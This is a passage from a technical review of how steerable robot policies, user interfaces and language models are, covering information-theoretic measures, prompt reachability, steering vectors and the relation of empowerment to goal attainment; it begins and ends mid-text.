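The proof then assumes that $\mathrm{TV}$ is at least some number $\varepsilon$ at every steerable state, so every steerable state must have at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2$ nats of information. The coverage ratio therefore can't exceed the share of states that reach this threshold.

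The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, which can be false. Suppose a robot is driving down a corridor towards a junction. "Turn left at the junction" and "turn right at the junction" both require it to go straight for now, so the information is 0, although the robot may turn as told when it gets there. Chen and colleagues report that it is already easy to switch a robot arm between putting the bowl on the plate and putting it on the stove. Both tasks begin with reaching for the bowl, so a perfectly steerable arm could make the same movement under either instruction. Low information rules out steerability only where the two tasks require different movements immediately.

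High information doesn't establish steerability either, as Chen and colleagues point out. Each instruction might produce a different wrong movement. They suggest dividing the information by the total entropy of the actions, so that states with very variable movements don't score highly for that reason alone. Dividing by entropy still doesn't detect wrong movements, and the ratio has no sensible meaning when the entropy is zero or negative, as it can be for a continuous quantity.

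*DeRail* provides a clear case in which information is present but insufficient. At many states, π0.5 planned visibly different movements for different instructions, yet the arm still drifted towards the wrong object. The researchers found that they could improve switching by exaggerating the difference. In the simplest version, they asked the model what it would do under the new instruction and under the old one, and then used

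$$a_{\text{final}} = a_{\text{new}} + w\,(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}),$$

with $w = 0.6$. On a second simulated benchmark, this raised the success rate of an older model, π0, from 6.7% to 35.4% without any retraining. A fuller version, which also steers away from other tasks whose usual paths pass nearby, reached 45.4%. On a physical arm that had to switch between a red and a blue block, the fuller version raised the number of successes from 22 to 52 out of 80.

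Without noise, two planned movements that differ by a millimetre identify the instruction as reliably as two that differ by 20 cm. Increasing the difference therefore adds no information in principle, but it can determine whether the hand reaches the right block.

### Why robots stop listening

A likely cause lies in how people collect training data. An operator usually demonstrates one task many times in the same scene, so the picture alone reveals the instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the problem as an inequality. For an instruction $\ell$, an action $a$ and an image $v$,

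$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

If the image determines the instruction, the right-hand side is 0, and the model cannot learn from the data to use the instruction. *APT* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that each recording contains many images but only one instruction.

Lian and colleagues tested this by training a model without instructions. It still succeeded 86% to 99.6% of the time on three sets of LIBERO tasks in which each scene has only one task. In LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share a scene, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for a model that received instructions.

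LIBERO-Goal therefore requires a robot to use the instruction at the start. Once the arm has moved, however, the image can reveal the task. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell apart two runs in the same scene with different instructions, using only the model's internal representation of the images. The classifier did poorly before the robot grasped an object and almost perfectly afterwards. A robot that has learned to continue whatever task the image suggests will follow its first instruction and ignore the next. In an extreme example from *DeRail*, a robot whose model had been trained on the instruction "remain still" often kept moving when given that instruction in the middle of a task.

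The inequality applies to the training data, but a tester can still pair an image with an unexpected instruction. *DeRail* tested π0.5 this way and traced the result through the network. The differences between instructions persisted throughout the part that processes language but became much weaker in the part that generates movements.

### Training robots to switch

Chen and colleagues use their measure to decide where a robot needs more training. They find states where the measured information is low and connect each to a similar point in a demonstration of a different task, which gives the robot an example of switching. In simulation, they then let the retrained robot practise and train it again on its successful attempts. The whole procedure raised the steerability score by 11 percentage points. If π0.5 started at 0.403, it would reach about 0.51 and still fail almost half of the switches.

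They also tested a physical robot in a kitchen scene with four tasks. The original π0.5 model switched successfully 7% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on demonstrations of the four tasks) raised this to 33%, and adding the switching examples raised it to 73%. The researchers skipped the practice stage because it would have taken too long on hardware.

The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. The paper also lists results for five individual switches, which average 24%, 40% and 84%. Each result is a multiple of 20%, as it would be if each switch were tested five times. The original model switched from closing the oven to putting the bowl on the shelf 100% of the time, although it succeeded at the bowl task only 20% of the time when that was its first instruction. After ordinary fine-tuning, it never made that switch. However, the three versions rank in the same order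 in both sets of figures, and the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning to *ReSteer* is large in each.

This is good evidence that examples of switching help, but it doesn't test whether the information measure found the right states. To test that, Chen and colleagues trained one robot on 50 examples starting from low-information states and another on 50 random examples. The first switched successfully 80% of the time and the second 75%, a difference of one success in twenty.

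### Learning an interface without knowing the task

In *First Contact*, Reddy and colleagues wanted an interface that could learn what a user's commands mean without being given the user's goal. For example, someone might control a prosthetic hand with muscle signals that have no obvious translation into movements.

They assume that people give more consistent commands when an interface is intuitive. Their score therefore combines how well the user's command $x$ determines the next state $s'$ with how predictable the command is from the present state $s$:

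$$I(x;s) + I(x;s' \mid s) = I\big(x;(s,s')\big).$$

The second term on the left measures control, and it would be the same for a normal keyboard and one with shuffled keys. The first term is meant to favour the interface people find easier.

In the main experiment, 12 people used a mouse to move a cursor to a target. The interface rotated their commands by an angle unknown to them, so that moving the mouse up might send the cursor sideways. After every ten attempts, a program estimated the score and chose a new angle to try, for up to 300 attempts. It had no access to the target or to the person's success. People nevertheless reached the target much faster with the angles it found than with random ones. Across users and angles, the score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with how close the cursor stayed to the target. (A rank correlation measures how well one quantity predicts the order of another.)

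The program settled on almost no rotation for some people and on about 180 degrees, which reverses every command, for others. Participants said a reversed mouse was fairly easy to use and angles near 90 degrees were the hardest. Their average agreement with "I felt in control" was 4.92 out of 7 with the learned interface and 4.08 with random angles, but the difference was not statistically significant.

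It is less clear why the score worked. Writing out both terms gives

$$[H(x)-H(x\mid s)] + [H(x\mid s)-H(x\mid s,s')] = H(x)-H(x\mid s,s').$$

The term for inconsistent commands, $H(x \mid s)$, cancels, so inconsistency lowers the score only when the cursor's movement fails to reveal the command. A rotation loses no information while the cursor can move freely. One possible explanation for the correlation of 0.87 is that people using a difficult angle often got stuck at the edge of the screen, where several commands have the same effect. The program's estimates were also rough because it trained its estimator only briefly, to avoid keeping people waiting. The correlation is therefore evidence that this score can pick out a usable mouse, but not that it does so by detecting confusion.

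In the other live test, the only user was the first author, who played the video game Lunar Lander with hand gestures. After 200 attempts, he usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed successfully. The interface had only eight adjustable numbers. Lian and colleagues have since used a related objective to train a robot model with about four billion parameters, rewarding actions that reveal more about the instruction than the image does. This raised the success rate on a benchmark with unfamiliar scenes from 55.2% to 66.5%. However, they trained the model on recorded demonstrations, without a person adapting to the machine.

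### The effect of delay

Reddy and colleagues also applied their score to 540,000 time steps of recordings from four earlier studies, in which people typed with their eyes, controlled a simulated robot arm or played Lunar Lander. The score's average rank correlation with task success was 0.43, about half the figure for the mouse.

In one of the Lunar Lander studies, the correlation was strongly negative at first. An automatic assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. This weakened the link between each command and the next movement, but kept the craft in the air long enough for the player to influence where it ended up. When Reddy and colleagues instead measured a command's effect on the state at the end of the game, the correlation became positive.

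The order can reverse, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a pilot wants to land on the left or right pad and repeats the same command about forty times. Without help, the craft carries out every command but crashes at the same spot in 80% of flights. With help, it carries out only 60% of the commands but reaches the chosen pad 90% of the time.

| | Information about the next movement (bits) | Information about the final position (bits) |
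|---|---|---|
| Without help | 1 | 0.2 |
| With help | 0.03 | 0.53 |

Reddy and colleagues used the longer delay for this study and for one of the robot-arm tasks. They changed the delay for Lunar Lander after seeing the players' results, so the positive correlation there is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. They acknowledge that choosing the delay requires knowing whether a user wants to control what happens next or what happens by the end. An interface with no information about the user's task can't determine this from the score.

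The same problem affects *ReSteer*. Its information estimate covers one short sequence of planned movements, ten steps in the π0.5 experiments, while its steerability score depends on whether the robot eventually completes the task. If a robot overrides an operator's command in order to avoid a collision, and then does what the operator asked, the estimate could be low at the moment of the command even though the robot is highly steerable.

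## How far can prompts and internal edits set what a language model does?

When a robot fails to switch tasks, it may have ignored the new instruction or lacked the skill to carry it out. The same doubt arises when a language model writes the wrong thing. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) removed this doubt in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* by asking people to get a model to reproduce something it had already produced. If people failed, the reason could not be that the model was unable to produce it.

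An operator has two kinds of input to a language model: the prompt, which is the text the model receives, and direct changes to the numbers the model computes internally, which require access to the running model.

### Outputs that people can't reach

Vafa and colleagues start from a user who has a reward function $r$, which scores how well each possible output would suit that user. Let $X$ be the set of all outputs, $S_m$ the set that model $m$ can produce, and $h(m,r)$ the output that the user ends up with. If $r^*_A$ is the best score available in a set $A$, the user's shortfall has two parts:

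$$r^*_X - r(h(m,r)) = \underbrace{r^*_X - r^*_{S_m}}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{r^*_{S_m} - r(h(m,r))}_{\text{steerability gap}}.$$

For example, suppose the ideal headline for an article scores 10, the best one the model can write scores 9, and the one the user gets scores 5. The producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4. When the goal is something the model has already written, the producibility gap is 0 and the steerability gap accounts for the whole shortfall.

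The larger of their two studies used ten image generators. Participants saw a picture and had five attempts to write a prompt that would recreate it, seeing the result after each attempt. Other people then rated 60% of the recreations as unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

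For language models, the goal was a news headline that the model had rewritten in a particular style. Participants saw the original and the rewritten version and had five attempts to write a prompt that would turn the first into the second. They could not use words from the goal, since that would have let them dictate it. Across five models, raters were very satisfied with about 17% of the results. The last attempt beat the first in 47% of comparisons, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, so there is no sign that revising the prompt helped.

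Banning words from the goal makes this harder than ordinary use, where people can quote the phrase they want, and few people need one exact headline. The five models date from 2024, and later ones may do better. The result is still striking, because the researchers had used a prompt to produce each headline, so one certainly exists.

A channel can have a high capacity even if its user can't reliably get the output they want, because capacity assumes an operator who knows which input produces which output. Suppose a model can write 1,024 headlines, each triggered by a different code word, with no visible pattern. The capacity is 10 bits, and an operator with the code book can get any headline on the first attempt. An operator without it who tries five code words has about a 0.5% chance of getting the headline they want.

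Unlike arbitrary codes, real prompts mean something to people, but what the model does with a prompt often differs from how people read it. In 54% of first attempts with the image generators, judges thought the prompt described the goal better than it described the picture the model made. Participants also seem to have learned little from their failures. Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite each participant's first prompt without seeing the goal or any of the pictures. With the same number of attempts, these rewrites produced 52% of the improvement that people achieved, and with 20 attempts they produced 87%. Much of the participants' apparent progress may therefore come from having several tries.

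An image generator's output also depends on random noise, which is set by a number called a seed, so the same prompt gives different pictures with different seeds. When the researchers restricted one model to fewer seeds, people could steer it more accurately, but it could produce fewer kinds of picture. A model with only one possible output has no steerability gap, yet its channel capacity is 0 bits. A small steerability gap is therefore evidence of much control only if the model can also produce a wide range of pictures.

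Changing the form of the input helped more than extra attempts did. In another study, of 500 people using an older image generator, some participants wrote only the first prompt. At each later step, they kept their current picture or picked one of two variations. A choice among three options carries at most 1.58 bits, far less than a written sentence can. Yet people could recognise an improvement more easily than they could describe one. When the program had learned from simulated users how large to make the variations, the last picture beat the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% for people who rewrote their prompts, and the average improvement was more than twice as large.

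### Searching for a prompt that works

A computer search may find a suitable prompt when a person can't. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, used such searches to investigate how many outputs have a prompt that produces them. They borrowed their central idea, the reachable set, from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how an input signal can drive a machine to a desired state. The reachable set contains every output that some permitted input can produce.

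Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Bhargava and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and allowed the search to put up to ten tokens in front of each. A target token counted as reachable if some choice of those tokens made it the model's most likely next token. They call a model $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a set of passages and targets if prompts of at most $k$ tokens fail to reach no more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the targets. The results for prompts of up to ten tokens were:

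| Target token | Share reached |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the article | At least 97% on all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens that the model rated most likely | At least 85% on all three models |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking, from most to least likely | 46% on the model Falcon-7b |

Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. All the shares are lower bounds, because a search can miss a prompt that works.

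Bhargava and colleagues do not convert these shares into bits, but a rough conversion is possible. Their model always wrote its most likely token, which makes it deterministic, so the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable tokens. They give the vocabulary of the Falcon models as 65,536 tokens, so the capacity would be 16 bits if prompts could reach every token and about 14.9 bits if they could reach 46% of them. In the second case, the operator could not reach more than half of the tokens, but the capacity would be only 7% lower.

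This high figure applies to a single token. The search was also given the target in advance and could use meaningless strings as prompts. The participants who tried to recreate a headline had to write in ordinary language and get a whole sentence right. The two studies are compatible because a short prompt may exist for a great many outputs while people may have little chance of finding it.

Bhargava and colleagues prove that some outputs of self-attention, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information, are out of reach for any prompt of a given length. The output at each position is a sum of contributions from the prompt and from the fixed passage. The passage's contribution has one part that points towards the desired output and another at right angles to it, which the prompt has to cancel. The theorem sets a limit on how much the prompt can cancel, proportional to the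 number of prompt tokens. If the part at right angles exceeds that limit, no prompt of that length works. The proof covers one layer of self-attention, not a whole model, which has many layers with other operations between them.

A successor extends the approach to entire replies and to conversations with several turns. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, choose a measurable property of the reply, such as its length or formality, and divide the possible values into $N$ bins. They then sample prompts and record which bins the replies fall into. To be sure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, of finding every bin that has at least a probability $p$ of occurring, it is enough to take

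$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

samples. With ten bins, $p = 0.05$ and 95% confidence, this comes to 104 samples, whatever the model. Repeating the procedure from many opening prompts and keeping the bins that come up every time gives an estimate of the controllable set, the values that a user can reach from any starting point. Cheng and colleagues report that current language and image models are seldom fully controllable in this sense even on simple tasks, and that the results vary a lot between models and tasks.

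The reachable set that Cheng and colleagues estimate can be smaller or larger than an operator's real control. The estimate will usually miss a reply that only one rare prompt produces, although an operator who knows the prompt could use it every time. If a model's replies had random lengths regardless of the prompt, they would fill every length bin, but the model's capacity would be 0. Cheng and colleagues recognise that dependence on the input is a separate matter, and include it in their list of three assumptions behind attempts to control a model: that the output is reachable, that it is reachable from every starting point, and that it depends on the input.

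### Steering vectors

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that an operator adds to them:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the original list, $\mathbf{v}$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. One common way to find $\mathbf{v}$ is to average the activations over texts that express a concept, such as refusal, and subtract the average over texts that don't. Another is to train a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from the activations, and use its weights as $\mathbf{v}$.

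A vector that detects a concept well may do little when someone adds it to the activations. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why by splitting its effect into three factors. They measure how strongly the model expresses a concept by the total probability of the next tokens that go with it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small push along $\mathbf{v}$, the change in this probability is approximately $\alpha$ times

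$$\underbrace{\sigma_{\mathbf{p}}(J\mathbf{v})}_{\text{capacity}} \times \underbrace{\sigma_{\mathbf{p}}(\mathbf{r}_c)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \times \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_{\mathbf{p}}(\mathbf{r}_c, J\mathbf{v})}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. $J\mathbf{v}$ lists how fast each logit changes as the push grows. The list $\mathbf{r}_c$ has a 1 for each token that goes with the concept and a 0 for every other token. $\sigma_{\mathbf{p}}$ and $\mathrm{Corr}_{\mathbf{p}}$ are the standard deviation and correlation, with each token weighted by its current probability $\mathbf{p}$. The formula holds because the conversion from logits to probabilities makes the change equal to the covariance of $\mathbf{r}_c$ and $J\mathbf{v}$, and a covariance is the product of the two standard deviations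 and the correlation.

Capacity is high when the push changes the logits of likely tokens by different amounts, because raising them all equally would leave the probabilities unchanged. Responsiveness equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the total probability that the concept's tokens already have. It is 0.5 when $P$ is 50%, 0.3 when $P$ is 10% and 0.03 when $P$ is 0.1%. It also falls as $P$ approaches 100%, when the concept's probability has little room left to rise. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if the push favours other tokens over the concept's own.

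For example, if the capacity is 2, the responsiveness is 0.3 and the alignment is 0.5, a push of strength 0.1 raises the probability of the concept's tokens from 10% to about 13%. If the alignment is −0.5, the same push lowers it from 10% to about 7%.

### What limits the effect of a vector

Shafran and Geva tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 50 concepts. They added vectors to the activations for 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for capacity, responsiveness and alignment. When only capacity was low, the effect was 84% smaller than when all three factors were high. When only responsiveness was low, it was 95% smaller. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that a vector for a concept made the model less likely to express it. When all three factors were low, the effect was almost zero.

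Because the formula multiplies the factors, some loss was certain for small pushes. The experiment also showed that low values are common in ordinary text and that the losses are large. Exactly one factor was low in 26% to 31% of the cases the researchers kept for the comparison. The exact percentages depend on their choice to compare the top and bottom quarters.

One example shows how alignment can outweigh capacity. The researchers add a vector for "green" at different positions in the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The last position has the highest capacity, but its alignment is only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Adding the vector at that earlier word raises the probability of "green" as the next word 3.2 times as much as adding it at the last position.

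Capacity is concentrated in few directions. To count them, Shafran and Geva used the participation ratio, which is $n$ if the model is equally sensitive to $n$ directions and insensitive to all others, and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. The median was between 23 and 47 for the four models, or about 1% of the available dimensions. A vector that lies mostly outside these directions has little effect, even if it detects a concept well. When the researchers confined probes to the 128 most sensitive directions, the median steering score rose by 17% on one model, 118% on another, and less than 118% on the other two. The probes' accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

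The best direction for a concept also changes with the text. The best directions for the same concept in two different passages usually had a cosine similarity below 0.2 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). A fixed vector is therefore a compromise across passages, and an operator who tests it on one passage learns only a little about how well it will work on another.

Responsiveness limits what even a perfect vector can do. At strengths that kept the text fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5%. Random vectors showed the same pattern, which suggests that the limit comes from the passage rather than the choice of vector. Bhargava and colleagues found prompts that turned the least likely tokens into the most likely, but they checked only one token and did not require the text to make sense. Stronger vectors also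 moved probability to unlikely tokens in some models, once fluency had broken down.

### How this "capacity" relates to Shannon's

The capacity in Shafran and Geva's formula is a local sensitivity. It describes one direction in one passage, and doubling the length of $\mathbf{v}$ doubles it. Shannon's channel capacity is a maximum over all the ways an operator might use a set of inputs. When the output is the next token, it can't exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

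The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence connects the two. Between the model's output with and without a small push, it is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\,\sigma_{\mathbf{p}}(J\mathbf{v})^2$$

nats. Shafran and Geva compared this prediction with the actual change in the output for 64 random directions at 14 strengths, and the two agreed closely.

Mutual information is the average KL divergence between the output distribution under each input and the overall output distribution. Suppose an operator tosses a coin to decide whether to add $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ to the activations or subtract it. If the push is small, the mutual information between the coin and the next token is about the same $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\sigma_{\mathbf{p}}(J\mathbf{v})^2$. With a capacity of 2 and a strength of 0.1, this is 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits. The squared capacity corresponds to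 the gain in the water-filling formula. To find the Shannon capacity for small pushes, one would limit their average squared strength and put all of it into the most sensitive direction. Shafran and Geva do not take this step, which they do not need for their purpose.

The KL divergence also doesn't show which way the output moves. Adding and subtracting a small vector give the same divergence, although one may promote a concept and the other suppress it. The sign of the alignment distinguishes the two, but someone must first specify the concept they want.

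### When does steering succeed?

The three-factor formula describes how small pushes change token probabilities, but an operator usually wants a complete reply that expresses the concept and still answers the question. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 concepts and 50 prompts on three small models, at many steering strengths, for about 1.4 million replies. Another language model sorted the replies into those that lacked the concept, those that succeeded, and those that no longer answered the prompt coherently. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 600 replies.

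As the strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. Averaged over all the strengths tested, it was between 11% and 23%, depending on the model and the method. Many of those strengths were far too low or too high, so an operator who tuned the strength would do better. But the right strength varied widely between concepts, and on two of the models, probes needed about 20 times the strength that differences of averages did. Vectors for surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, worked less often than vectors for a style or a persona.

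In one of the researchers' examples, a vector for "contains emojis" at excessive strength turns an answer about machine learning into a row of emojis. At that strength, the output may show which vector the operator chose without being useful, like the movements of a robot that makes a different wrong movement for each instruction.

Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which of the three groups a full reply would fall into, using a comparison of the activations with and without the vector over the first six tokens. On concepts that were not in its training data, the classifier scored about 0.7, where 1 is perfect and random guessing among three equally common outcomes would give about 0.33. That is accurate enough to save much of the work of searching for a good strength, but many predictions about individual replies are still wrong.

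Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for warning signs before any steering takes place. They took the two sets of activations used to build a steering vector and divided the squared distance between their averages by the total spread within the sets. Across six models and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, or 0.74 after they adjusted for differences between the question sets. In an artificial case where they knew the concept's true direction, a high ratio went with a vector close to that direction. The likely explanation is that messy examples yield a vector that partly represents something else, though the researchers stress that their evidence is correlational.

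Bhattarai and Alhanai define steerability more narrowly than success, as the rate at which the gap between the logits of the desired and undesired answers grows with the strength of the vector. If the gap grows by 2.3, the odds in favour of the desired answer rise tenfold. From even odds, that raises its probability from 50% to 91%. From odds of 1 to 1,000, it raises the probability from 0.1% to 1%, and the model still almost always gives the undesired answer. Steerability is the same in both cases because it leaves out responsiveness. They also did not test whether steering harmed the fluency of longer replies.

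The studies disagree somewhat about how much the text matters. Shafran and Geva found that the best direction varied greatly between passages, whereas Fan and colleagues found more variation between concepts than between prompts. This may be because a full reply gives a vector many chances to take effect, so a poor match at one token matters less.

### Has anyone measured the capacity from operator to model?

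None of these studies estimates a Shannon capacity from an operator to a language model. They measure how many outputs are reachable, how satisfied people are, or how far a push moves the output. The closest figure, 14.9 bits, follows from the results for Falcon-7b and covers one token under ideal prompts. Song and colleagues estimate the empowerment of language-model agents, but this describes the channel from an agent's actions to its surroundings, so an agent could score highly while ignoring its operator.

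Estimating the capacity for whole replies looks feasible on a small scale. A tester could fix a list of prompts, sample many replies to each, and sort the replies into bins for length or formality, as Cheng and colleagues do. This would give the probability of each bin for each prompt, from which the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm could compute the capacity. Suppose prompts ask for ten levels of formality, but each reliably produces one of only three distinguishable levels. The capacity would then be 1.58 bits, compared with 3.32 bits if all ten were distinguishable.

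## Does a high figure mean that the operator gets what was asked for?

Suppose a robot told to turn left or right does the opposite 90% of the time. Its capacity is about 0.53 bits, the same as that of a robot that obeys 90% of the time, because the turn is equally good evidence of the instruction in both cases. But an operator who asks for the turn they want gets it 90% of the time from the obedient robot and only 10% of the time from the reversing one.

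An operator who knew about the reversal could get what they wanted 90% of the time by asking for the opposite. A measure can distinguish the two robots only if it includes what people want and what they would do to get it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment with individual power and goal revelation, two measures that include goals.

### Individual power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines power as the ability to attain a wide range of goals. This definition is inspired by the economist Amartya Sen's "capability approach", which judges how well off people are by what they can do.

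They start from a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal $g$, the capability $C_h(s,g)$ is the probability that person $h$, starting in state $s$, would attain the goal if they pursued it, with a discount for each step of delay. Individual power combines the capabilities into one score:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

Someone who can attain any one of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits. The exponent $\zeta$ sets how much reliability matters. With $\zeta = 1$, a person who can attain either of two goals with certainty and a person who has a 50% chance of attaining any one of four both have 1 bit. With $\zeta = 2$, the first still has 1 bit, but the second has 0.

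Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a set of requirements. For example, adding an unattainable goal to the list should not change the score, and a person's powers in two unconnected situations should add up. They also require reliable attainment to count for more, so $\zeta$ must be above 1, and they suggest 2. If chance alone picks one of $k$ outcomes, $\zeta = 2$ gives a power of $-\log_2 k$, compared with $\log_2 k$ for a person who decides the outcome completely. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow $\zeta = 1$, which makes the sum a plain total of probabilities.

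The score depends on how the operator would pursue each goal. With $\zeta = 1$ and no discount, an operator who asks for what they want has a power of $\log_2(0.9 + 0.9) \approx 0.85$ bits with the obedient robot and $\log_2(0.1 + 0.1) \approx -2.32$ bits with the reversing one. For an operator who always asks for the opposite, the two figures swap.

The score can also account for human error. Suppose each button on a remote control leads to a different outcome, and people sometimes press the wrong one. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person finds the right button out of $k$ with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta} + k - 1)$, where a higher $\beta$ means a more careful person. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, individual power peaks at about 2.4 bits with 19 buttons and falls to 1.5 bits with 100. Capacity rises from 4.25 to 6.64 bits over the same range, because it is calculated as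 if nobody pressed a button by mistake.

### Goal revelation

Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal and what happens afterwards. Let $G$ be the goal, drawn from a list of $N$ equally likely ones, and let $\xi$ be the sequence of states over a fixed number of steps. Then

$$\mathrm{Rev}(s) = I(G;\xi \mid s) = H(G \mid s) - H(G \mid \xi, s).$$

This figure is how much an observer of events learns, on average, about which goal the person was pursuing. It is at most $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of possible goals, and it is 0 if the person behaves the same way whatever they want. It doesn't depend on whether the person attains the goal, so an observer learns 0.53 bits about the operator's wishes from either the obedient robot or the reversing one.

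Information about the goal can be lost in two ways. Suppose an operator has four goals but a remote with only two buttons, and uses each button for two goals. Different goals then lead to the same behaviour, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call aliasing, and this removes 1 of the 2 bits. If the robot also does the wrong thing 10% of the time, different behaviour can lead to the same events, which they call ambiguity, and this removes another 0.47 bits. The goal revelation is the remaining 0.53 bits. They prove that the shortfall always splits exactly into these two parts.

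### A chain of bounds

Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

$$\underbrace{B(s)}_{\text{floor from attainment}} \le \underbrace{I(G;\xi \mid s)}_{\text{goal revelation}} \le \underbrace{I(A_h \to \xi \mid s)}_{\text{directed information}} \le \underbrace{\mathfrak{E}_h(s)}_{\text{empowerment}}.$$

$A_h$ stands for the person's actions over the whole period. The directed information from actions to events measures how much the person's actual behaviour influences events. It can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over all possible ways of choosing actions, and the person's behaviour is one of them. The gap is often large, because a person with $N$ goals needs at most $\log_2 N$ bits to express a choice among them, even if the environment would allow many more.

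Goal revelation can't exceed directed information, because a goal can affect events only through the person's actions. The difference between the two is influence that the goal does not explain:

$$I(A_h \to \xi \mid s) - I(G;\xi \mid s) = I(A_h \to \xi \mid G, s).$$

For example, suppose people toss a coin to decide which of two doors to walk through, whatever they want on the other side. The choice of door adds 1 bit of influence but reveals nothing about their goal. The difference between influence and information about the goal is 0 if people's actions follow entirely from their goal and what they see. The proof uses directed information because people react to events. The standard theorem that information can only shrink as it passes along a chain applies only if the chain runs one way. Massey proved the version that allows events to affect later actions.

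The floor comes from a guessing argument. Suppose that no sequence of events can satisfy two goals on the list. An observer can then guess that a person wanted whichever goal the events satisfied. If people attain their goals 90% of the time, this guess is right at least 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone can be about a quantity that they usually guess correctly. This gives

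$$B = \log_2 N - h(1-c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1), \qquad c = \frac{2^{I_h(s)}}{N}.$$

With $\zeta = 1$ and no discount, $c$ is the average probability of attaining a goal. If $c$ is below $1/N$, which is what a random guess would achieve, the floor is 0. With four goals:

| Average attainment | Individual power (bits) | Floor on goal revelation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.21 |
| 75% | 1.58 | 0.79 |
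| 90% | 1.85 | 1.37 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 |

Individual power can't replace the floor in the chain, because it can exceed the channel's capacity. If a person attains each of four goals in half of their attempts, and failures are split equally among the other three, the channel's capacity is 0.21 bits but the person's individual power is 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a perfectly rational person making a single choice among outcomes, individual power with $\zeta = 1$ is never lower than empowerment.

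The chain implies that a low capacity rules out high attainment. If an operator has two goals and a capacity of 0.03 bits, the floor can't exceed 0.03 bits, so average attainment is at most about 60%. With four goals and a single press of a two-button remote, the chain limits average attainment to 81%, though the real maximum is 50% because each button can serve only one goal reliably. A high capacity doesn't guarantee high attainment, as two counterexamples show.

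### Influence over things that nobody wants

In the counterexample about capacity, a person stands in a hall with four rooms leading off it and a board of seven switches. The person wants to be in one of the rooms and has three steps. At each step they can try to enter a room, try to flip a switch, or wait. The robot decides whether the doors or the switches work.

If only the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven switches or none at each step, which gives eight distinguishable options. Three steps allow $8^3 = 512$ different sequences of events, so the empowerment is 9 bits. If only the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall. That makes 13 different sequences, so the empowerment is 3.70 bits.

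| What works | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Attainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Doors | 3.70 | 2 | 100% |

The useless board has 5.30 bits more capacity than the doors, so an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment would lock the doors. This margin has no upper limit. With six steps, the board gives 18 bits and the doors give 4.64. A person could try to use the switches to signal which room they want, but this would raise goal revelation to at most 2 bits and would not open a door.

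Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that such cases are likely, because people's goals are few and coarse compared with the number of states the world can be in. Someone who wants a clean room doesn't care about the position of each dust particle. Capacity grows with everything a person can affect, whether or not anyone would want to affect it.

A coarser outcome would solve this particular problem. If the tester recorded only where the person ends up, the board would give 0 bits and the doors $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. But to choose that outcome, the tester would have to know that people care about rooms and not switches, which is much the same information as a list of goals.

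### A scrambled interface

The other counterexample shows that attainment can change while goal revelation stays the same. An interface has a 90% chance of giving a person whichever of two things they want. Otherwise it jams, in the same way for both. An observer learns the goal when the interface works and learns nothing about the goal when it jams, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the two connections are swapped, the person always gets the wrong thing unless the interface jams. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but attainment falls from 90% to 0.

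| Interface | Goal revelation (bits) | Attainment | Floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
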